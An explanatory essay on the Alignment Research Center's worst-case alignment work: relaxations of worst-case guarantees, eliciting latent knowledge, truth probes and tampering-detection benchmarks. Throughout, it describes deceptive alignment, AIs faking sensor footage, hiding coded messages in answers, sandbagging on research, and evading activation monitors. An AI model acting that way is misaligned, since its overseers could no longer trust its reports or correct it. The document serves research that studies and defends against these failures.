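# Relaxing Worst-Case Alignment Problems into Tractable Ones

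## What a worst-case guarantee asks for, and how it can be weakened

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Most of its methods are empirical: researchers train a system, test it, and correct what goes wrong. A smaller line of work looks for methods that would succeed on any system, however its developers trained it and whatever it conceals. This requires a worst-case guarantee, a claim that holds for every model, or every input, in a stated class, including the least favourable one. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Several of the problems ARC posed proved intractable as stated, and researchers replaced them with weaker versions, known as relaxations.

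### Why passing tests is not enough

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They repeatedly run the network on examples, measure its error, and nudge every weight in the direction that slightly reduces the error. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. This training controls the network's average performance on inputs like the training examples. When later inputs differ from those examples, which researchers call distribution shift, good performance may not carry over.

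Suppose a model takes a 100-bit string as input and its output is either acceptable or catastrophic. Testers try a million random strings, and every output is acceptable. If the true rate of catastrophic outputs were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3 in a million. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which is good enough for many purposes. But there are $2^{100}$ possible strings, roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so a rate just under that limit would allow nearly $4 \times 10^{24}$ bad ones. If there is exactly one bad string, the million tests had less than one chance in $10^{24}$ of hitting it. A model with one bad string is almost exactly as likely to pass every test as a model with none, so the results give the testers almost no evidence about which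 one they have. Testing every string would take about 40 billion years at a trillion strings per second.

One bad string in $10^{30}$ hardly matters if the inputs in actual use are random too. It matters when something steers the inputs towards that string, or when the model itself chooses when to act badly. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists both dangers: users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had, and an intelligent system may avoid acting badly whenever it suspects that it is in training.

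That second danger is called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many of five rounds as possible. The developers correct the robot after a wrong move in the first two rounds and leave it alone in the last three. If it goes to B in the first round, the correction makes it go to A in every later round, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it is never corrected and reaches B three times. A robot that knows the rules would therefore behave perfectly in training despite having the wrong goal.

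The example gives the robot every fact it needs, so it shows only that deception can benefit the robot. Hubinger and colleagues argue that for deception to happen in practice, the model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the model must understand that training selects for something and roughly what, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. They treat how likely these conditions are as a separate question from whether they are possible.

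Passing a test normally raises confidence in a model because bad models tend to fail, but a deceptively aligned model that recognises the test will pass too. Adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model on them, has the same problem. Distribution shift adds to the difficulty, since the model could wait for an input that testers cannot produce, such as ARC's example of the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve one day. The model does not even need to tell tests from real use. If it misbehaves at random with some tiny fixed probability, it will probably get through testing and probably misbehave at some point in deployment, because deployment lasts much longer.

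### Proposing algorithms and breaking them

Christiano's response, in *My research methodology*, is to look for a training algorithm that is competitive with ordinary ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in an egregiously misaligned model. He calls a model egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. The work alternates between proposing an algorithm and thinking up a way for it to fail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same procedure as a game between a builder and a breaker. The breaker supplies a test case, which describes how the model works inside and how the people around it make judgements in enough detail to show that the builder's training method would go wrong. Even an improbable test case defeats the method, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible.

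In one of Christiano's examples, the algorithm trains a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after some course of action, asks people to rate the predicted footage, and carries out the plan with the best ratings. He describes how this could fail. The model understands the world better than the raters do, so some of the available plans gather resources in ways no rater can see, then use them to make the cameras show fake footage that people like. The fake footage gets better ratings than real footage from any other plan, so the search picks it. Christiano does not claim to know if or when this would happen, but he discards the algorithm because nothing he knows about the world rules it out.

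A later round shows the limits of what counts as a "plausible" counterexample. The algorithm looked for a model of the world that a person could understand, and Christiano's counterexample was an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, with no explicit link to the concepts people use. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. He then replaced the atoms with a simpler description that would still be alien to people, and the same difficulty came back. He admits that such stories sound exotic, but argues that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning, which will contain many of the same steps.

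ARC starts on paper rather than by testing its ideas on existing models. Christiano's main reason is speed, because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. The failure can also come from a toy case, since the algorithm has to work there as well. A method that survives has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet examine. ARC acknowledges that the procedure may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story. He wanted experiments to run in parallel, partly because he thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insights were coming.

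*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, separates two arguments that bear on whether to reject an algorithm because of a model that training would almost never produce. Once a misaligned model exists, it may be looking for gaps in its overseers' defences, so closing only some of them achieves little, and planning for the worst is right. Gradient descent, however, is not searching for misaligned models. If half the models it might find were aligned, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. At that stage, the decision depends on how common the dangerous models are, and showing that they exist is not enough to reject the algorithm.

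So "every input" and "every model" need separate arguments. Deception is a strong argument for covering every input. The better argument for covering every model is an analogy with cryptography that Shlegeris also draws. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on the line, even though most lines have none, because a scheme that is secure against an eavesdropper also works without one. This is a good reason to try the hardest version of a problem first, but a much weaker reason to stay with that version after years without a solution.

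### Four ways to weaken the problem

Christiano's procedure already includes a way to weaken the worst-case guarantee. When every algorithm seems bound to fail, he examines the failure stories more closely. If they conflict with something he is willing to assume about the world, he adds that assumption and rules those stories out, which narrows the problem.

The most direct way to weaken a worst-case guarantee is to cover fewer models. Researchers can restrict a claim to models that gradient descent actually produces, to one architecture (how a network's parts are connected), or to networks with randomly chosen weights. The restriction may exclude the models people were worried about. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, a guide by an ARC researcher, recommends working temporarily on a simpler system, with the aim of building back up to the original one. Until that happens, any guarantee applies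 only to the simpler system.

Researchers can also keep the same class of models and ask an easier question about them. For the 100-bit model, they might ask what fraction of strings are bad instead of which ones are, and they could answer without identifying a single bad string. ARC does this in its work on estimating rare events. ARC also points out that such a fraction is mathematically well defined. Its earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check), depends on informal concepts such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. But if an adversary chooses the inputs, the fraction of bad strings under random inputs may be tiny and irrelevant.

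Another way to weaken the guarantee is to give the overseer extra help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished weights would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account of the current agenda, proposes letting the overseer watch training, so that it can note new structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. These notes, which ARC calls advice, then go to the program that estimates the model's behaviour. In principle the guarantee still covers every model in the class. But this help isn't always available, since someone who receives a finished model from a stranger has no record of its training. Other relaxations give the overseer a catastrophe detector, a program that labels outputs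 as catastrophic or not and that may be far too slow for everyday use.

Finally, researchers can lower the standard of success. They have little choice because, as ARC notes, accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary function that a computer can evaluate quickly is at least NP-hard. An efficient general method would therefore also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists widely believe have no efficient solution. For example, if a model misbehaves exactly on the inputs that satisfy some complicated logical formula, deciding whether it ever misbehaves is a standard NP-hard problem, which can become infeasible as inputs and formulas grow. ARC therefore wants estimates that are good enough to distinguish a model that sometimes decides to cause harm from one that never does. It does not need to know how often a benign model would cause a catastrophe by accident.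 Whether such estimates are achievable remains open.

Actual proposals often combine these ways of weakening a guarantee. One version of ARC's current conjecture about estimating a network's behaviour covers fewer models, because it concerns only average accuracy over random networks, and sets a lower standard, because an estimator only has to match random sampling.

### Independence from the current paradigm

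Relaxations also differ in how much they let a method depend on current AI systems. A method is paradigm-independent if it does not rely on a particular architecture, training method or kind of internal representation. This is a matter of degree, and a method can have one kind of independence without the others. A method that is independent of the learning algorithm works whether the weights came from gradient descent or some other search. A method that is independent of architecture works on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and on whatever replaces them. Independence from data is the most demanding kind, because the claim about the method has to hold for any training examples and any later inputs.

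Random testing works across learning algorithms and architectures because testers only have to run the model. However, its limit of 3 in a million applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. ARC's plan to watch training is meant to apply to many architectures, but it needs an observable training process that adds structure in steps small enough to notice.

An assumption about mathematics weakens a worst-case guarantee less than an assumption about models does. ARC states in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that its approach can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a network has an explanation. It calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle. The principle may be false, but if it is true, it holds for computations in general, so a change of architecture would not overturn it.

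We can therefore judge a relaxation by what the researchers weakened, what guarantee remains, and what they now assume about current models. In random testing of the 100-bit model, for example, the testers weakened the standard of success from no bad strings to few. They can still guarantee, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in a million for strings from the same random source. They assume nothing about the model's architecture, training or internals, but they do assume that later inputs will resemble the test inputs, and a deceptively aligned model would behave well until it received one that did not.

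## Eliciting latent knowledge: the original problem and why solutions failed

ARC's best-known worst-case problem, described in a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, concerns an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and contains a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system chooses plans by how people would rate the predicted result, as in Christiano's example of faked footage, and it can fail in the same way.

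The chosen plan might swap the diamond for a replica or feed the camera a false picture, and the raters would see a diamond either way. But the predictor can hardly get the footage right in these cases unless something in its calculations reflects the tampering. ARC calls this information latent knowledge. In the vault example, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" whatever the footage shows.

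More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to depend on them. ARC's reasons were that a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats them all, and that the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

A solution must work in the worst case, use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, and keep the predictions about as good. It only has to answer plain factual questions, where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. ARC has no formal definition of what a model "knows", so it counts a strategy as broken only in clear cases, such as when a model's correct prediction of the footage is based on a fake replacing the diamond, but the model reports that the diamond never moved.

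### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. An obvious way to train it is to collect situations in which people can be sure what happened, for instance by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is blatant, and to reward the reporter for giving the same answers people gave. The hope is that it will also answer truthfully when people cannot tell what happened.

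To see how this could fail, ARC assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows that show which depend on which. The rules of probability determine how evidence about some variables changes the estimates of the rest. The two nets can have very different variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

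One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. When someone asks whether the diamond is still there, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports which of the person's options matches that position. Another, the human simulator, ignores everything in the predictor except the actions and the footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

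| Situation | What the footage shows | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | A robber taking the diamond | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a false picture | The diamond | None, because people cannot tell | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on every labeled case, so they get the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator or the other reporter.

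Mistakes in the labels would make the problem worse, since the human simulator reproduces them and the direct translator is penalized for being right. ARC treats this as the more manageable problem. If the direct translator needed only 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, and people could skip any example they were unsure about.

### Why better labels do not help

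The natural repair is to add cases in which the footage misleads people but the label is correct. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

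AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Several proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, aim to make this kind of help trustworthy, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they work. Its counterexample is that teaching people everything the predictor knows might take too much computation. The predictor learned through gradient descent, whereas people learn through arguments and experiments they can follow, and there is no guarantee that both methods reach the same facts with the same amount of computation. ARC compares this to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far less computation than training a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If the same is true of the vault, the assistants will run out of computation before they have explained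 everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people the available computation allows would then pass every training question but miss an attack that depends on what the assistants left unexplained.

ARC also considered a more speculative method, imitative generalization, which would search directly for the change in people's beliefs that most improves their predictions, and have them adopt it. But the beliefs that predict best may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. People who adopted such beliefs could forecast the footage but couldn't tell whether the diamond was still there.

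All these attempts fail because a reporter that imitates the labeling procedure fits the labels as well as an honest reporter does. The imitator goes wrong only where the procedure does, and the training data has no correct labels for those cases. More data can reduce the number of such cases, but in the worst case some remain. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an early 2022 call for outside ideas, ARC wrote that it suspected better data would never be enough and that training would have to take account of the model's internal structure.

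### Penalising the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to do this with regularisers, which are penalties on how a model works as opposed to what it answers. If $L(r)$ is the loss of a reporter $r$, training would minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda P(r),$$

where $P(r)$ measures some feature of the reporter, such as its size, and $\lambda$ sets how much that feature counts. Since the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, training favours whichever has the smaller penalty. ARC needed a penalty that would be smaller for the direct translator whatever the predictor was like.

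Penalizing complexity could favor the direct translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the direct translator may have to grow as the predictor does, and ARC sees no obvious limit on that growth, while the human simulator's size depends only on the human's model.

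ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The inhabitants of such a world see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The predictor tracks individual cells. To translate from cells to objects, a reporter must store the full cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to their size. The inhabitants' rules for how objects behave grow much more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator is the shorter program, so a complexity penalty selects it.

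A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The human simulator must work through the human's entire model to answer even one question, while the direct translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, looking up the answer may mean reading a large share of them. The direct translator can still reuse difficult reasoning that the predictor has already done. To defeat the penalty, ARC therefore had to assume that the training questions never require really hard reasoning within the human's model. Deciphering an encrypted message would slow the human simulator down, but the predictor could not do it either, so the direct translator would have no reasoning to reuse. ARC left open the possibility that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the direct translator a large enough advantage in speed.

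Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, two scenarios might be almost identical, except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only where a person could see it, and this pattern might give it away. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that chooses its answers to satisfy whatever checks people are able to apply. The difficulty of doing this depends mostly on the people, while honest translation gets harder as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor, faking consistency may take less computation. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might make faking consistency take more computation than telling the truth.

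The case against these penalties gets weaker as the penalties get more elaborate. The complexity penalty fails if the predictor's concepts are different enough from ours. ARC's arguments against the other two rely on assumptions that it could not rule out but had no particular reason to believe.

### The prize contest

*Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. An entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had published, so that ARC would need to assume something new about the world to break it, but it did not have to solve ELK. In the published counterexamples, the predictor could be arbitrarily larger than the human's model, and the translation between them could be arbitrarily complex. Tampering could also be impossible for any later experiment to uncover, because the thief had connected the camera and the vault's devices to a convincing simulation instead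 of the real world.

According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges read 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had offered for an idea that it had not considered and that was either promising enough or needed a new insight to break. ARC published a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, so a prize meant only that an entry had forced ARC to make a further pessimistic assumption.

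The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator should be little help, since its answers contain only what is already in the footage. However, a reporter can hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then pointed out that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have no bearing on the others, so a reporter could choose its answers about them to carry a message. Excluding irrelevant questions would solve that problem, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering took place.

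Another group proposed training a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually stronger predictors. For a simple early predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would then need only a small adjustment, while switching to human simulation would always be a bigger change. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of making predictions and at first gives it very little weight. The predictions change smoothly, but the direct translator suddenly has to learn to translate the new method from scratch, and adding a human simulator may be simpler. Such a sudden change would also complicate ARC's later plan to track how a model's structure develops during training.

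Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This is some evidence that the simple ideas have run out, but it is weaker than the number of entries suggests, because the entrants all started from the same problem statement and had to answer the same list of counterexamples. ARC also described many of its decisions as fuzzy judgement calls.

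### Models whose concepts do not match ours

Almost all the counterexamples use a mismatch between the concepts in which the predictor represents the world and the concepts people use. ARC calls the task of finding the correspondence between them ontology identification, and *ARC's first technical report* describes this mapping as the core difficulty. The easiest example to picture is an AI that tracks atoms while people think about solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues thought such a clean difference unlikely. They worried more about messy internal workings that nobody would recognise as concepts. They also worried that the predictor might contain a process that learns or pursues goals, but they set this aside until they understood the simpler case.

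The mismatch between people's concepts and the predictor's is a serious problem because the worst-case requirement lets the breaker make it as large as the counterexample needs. ARC expects little trouble where the two sets of concepts are close. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a small grid in which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around in front of two cameras. ARC expected that simply training a model to tell a real diamond from a staged one would work there, because it saw very little reason for human simulation to be easier to learn than direct translation.

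One objection is that the test case is unrealistic, because neither neural networks nor people reason by updating a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that the breaker only needs a test case that is possible, and this one is. They add that a messier, real predictor probably does something similar some of the time, among other things. They also argue that it would be strange for a training method to produce honest reporters for complicated predictors but fail for such a simple one. They tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied.

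This defends the Bayes nets well, but it does less to defend the unlimited mismatch. ARC concedes that its picture of a predictor with more and more layers of physics between its variables and ours is not very realistic, and that the layers could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. For any actual predictor, then, the question is whether translating its concepts is more complex than simulating a person. ARC thought it plausible that translation would already be complex for existing networks, but gave no estimate for any of them. The counterexamples also don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. As with Shlegeris's point about gradient descent, someone who only needs good odds would want to know that before giving up on a method. ARC answered that it did not want to rely on luck, and that knowing where a strategy could break would help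 people watch for the failure even if no one ever found a worst-case solution.

The failures did not prove that ELK is impossible. In 2021 Christiano gave it about a 50% chance of being solvable in the worst case, and he and his co-authors were no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty beneath the technical ones. ARC nevertheless turned in late 2022 to mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to determine whether a diamond appears in the predicted footage for the usual reason, without requiring a translation of the predictor's beliefs. In a later overview of its research, ARC described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives it was no longer pursuing. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from late 2025, that ELK had made philosophical sense to him but that he had struggled to turn it into experiments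 on existing models. By the time he visited, ARC had organised its work around a different question, whether we can learn at least as much about a network's behaviour by analysing its structure as by running it on random samples.

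## Narrow elicitation: asking only about facts that can be checked

A solution to ELK must work for any predictor and any plain factual question, and this breadth is much of what makes the counterexamples effective. Researchers who work with existing models have mostly sought less general solutions. The term "narrow elicitation" refers to two different ways of limiting the problem.

### Two ways to narrow the question

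The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks only plain factual questions, to which human concepts clearly apply. It asks whether the diamond is in the vault, which is such a question even if the thief used unknown physics, but not whether a given future would be good for humanity. According to a comment under ARC's announcement of its 2021 report, these modest questions matter because the world may become strange faster than people can understand it. Restricting the questions in this way avoids disputes about values and definitions, but it doesn't help with translation, because the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers even about the diamond.

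The general problem has not become more promising since then. Friedl et al. (2026) define ELK formally with causal influence diagrams (graphs of how variables affect an agent's decisions and goals) and present their work as an impossibility result.

The other approach is to choose one fact in advance, usually whether someone tampered with the sensors, and try to extract only that. A detector for this fact doesn't have to translate the predictor's other beliefs, and it can use features specific to tampering. For example, a botched attempt may leave two cameras with inconsistent footage.

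### Training a probe on easy cases

Most experiments of both kinds use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". They run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, often at the last word. This gives a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ for each statement $x$. A linear probe then computes

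$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b),$$

where $\theta$ contains one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights of the model itself do not change. If this works, $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie apart from false ones, and researchers call it a truth direction.

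The researchers then freeze the probe and run it on harder statements. They know whether these statements are true, which nobody would in real use, but they use that knowledge only to score the probe.

A linear probe has an advantage over the reporters ARC considered, because it is too small to contain a model of how people reason. It can imitate human judgement only if the predictor already represents what a person would conclude. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it probably represents what many kinds of people believe. A probe could therefore still become a human simulator, by finding the direction for "people would say this" instead of the one for "this is true".

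The method works well on simple statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and predicts the truth of clear-cut statements with 94% accuracy.

### Searching without labels

Labels are the obvious weak point, since people can't supply them for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe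 can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe outputs a probability of being true for each version, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. For "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, but so do 0 and 1. The method therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "Yes". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, though they also describe a way to identify the "Yes" group without labels in principle.

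The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. In a further experiment, closer to ELK, the researchers began each prompt with wrongly answered questions to see whether the models would imitate the mistakes. Most did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model, at least, CCS could still find right answers in the activations when the output was wrong.

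A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss isn't specific to knowledge. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question that has a given property, such as an even number of letters, and the reverse for all other questions. Its two outputs for each question add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible, whatever the property is. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every such property. But it does mean that the loss alone gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. Which property a probe finds depends on which features stand out in the activations.

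Farquhar and colleagues then tested CCS on prompts where they had made a different feature stand out. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a set of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, or chance, and a substantial number of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not state her answer to the question at hand. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, while still classifying other topics well. These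 probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

Alice is a more serious problem than "Banana", which nobody would find at the end of a real dataset. Her beliefs are as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements may not exclude them, and Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many such people. They caution that the probe in the film-review experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, so CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but this helps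 little where nobody can supply the labels.

### Models that make mistakes on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also used labels, and tested whether a probe trained on easy cases would still work on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. This let them train probes on easy questions in prompts where the model was truthful, then apply them to prompts where it was not, including some with harder questions.

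They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% of it on questions harder than those in its training set. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.95 in truthful prompts and 0.35 in prompts with Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.88 with Bob in the prompt, and one that recovered 75% would score 0.80.

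This is the most encouraging of the early results, because people could not have got the right answer by asking the model. But the models were well suited to the method. Their training had taught them both the right answers and a fixed way of getting them wrong, and the simplest way to produce a systematic error may be to work out the right answer and then alter it. A model that says false things for some other reason need not do this. The researchers could also still check the answers to the harder questions.

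### Detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) focuses on a single fact, whether someone interfered with the measurements. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match what happened, and a larger untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The detector has the measurements for both parts but not the true outcomes for the untrusted part. It must separate real successes from fake ones, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur.

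One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object, some lines of code protect it and others rob it, and three final lines print the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and a text description of its contents. In one fake success, the robber's code removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and earlier code has overwritten the other two measurements so that they always come out right. Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy templates, none of which leads to tampering, and 76 hard ones. Each training set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs were fakes. The other datasets consist of:

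- stories by GPT-4 in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor;
- a puzzle about edits to a text, where the detector has to determine whether a particular condition triggered them;
- computer programs that may pass all their tests and still be wrong.

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained probes on its activations. The simplest probe learned from trusted cases only. Another learned to separate trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed with one another. If only one of three measurements is positive, someone may have tampered with them unsuccessfully, and the hope is that failed and successful tampering look similar in the model's activations.

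| Dataset | How the techniques did |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about a profit target | The probe trained on disagreeing measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Edits to a text | The same probe beat the baselines but fell short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Program correctness | None clearly beat the baselines |

How good the best detectors were on the diamond programs is unclear, because Roger and colleagues say in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that four did. On the stories, the probe that learned from trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate the fakes above the genuine successes. This is worse than a loss of accuracy on hard cases, because the pattern the probe learned from the easy cases tended to give the wrong answer on the hard ones.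 The failure on program correctness is less informative, since the model could barely predict the test results.

Roger and colleagues give two reasons why tampering might be easier to detect than an arbitrary fact. First, failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence, as when someone hacks one camera but not the other, whereas honest work done badly just produces bad measurements. Second, when the diamond is really there, its presence explains all the good measurements at once, as it does in the trusted cases, while a thief has to make the measurements agree by some other means. ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection also relies on this second difference.

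They call this view quite speculative. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail, and their method can't distinguish an AI that fools the cameras from one that defends the cameras against somebody else. Two of their datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may partly explain why the techniques did badly there.

Roger and colleagues think working tampering detection would solve the average case of narrow elicitation almost everywhere people can measure a concrete result soon after the AI acts. For example, an AI running a power plant could no longer get credit for hacking the electricity meters. However, tampering detection would not catch an AI that quietly held back on alignment research if people could recognise good research only once the whole problem was solved. The experiments also used fixed datasets, with no AI trying to avoid detection.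 *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that activation monitors can fail when a model is optimised against them.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly found truth probes to be more fragile than early results suggested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) collects the conflicting evidence. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and one group found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, so a probe for one task would be almost useless on another. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other kinds of data, but training on more than 40 varied datasets gave good results across tasks. The paper's explanation is that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from universal to domain-specific. If so, a probe trained on narrow data may find a domain-specific direction,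 and testing it on similar data would not reveal the problem.

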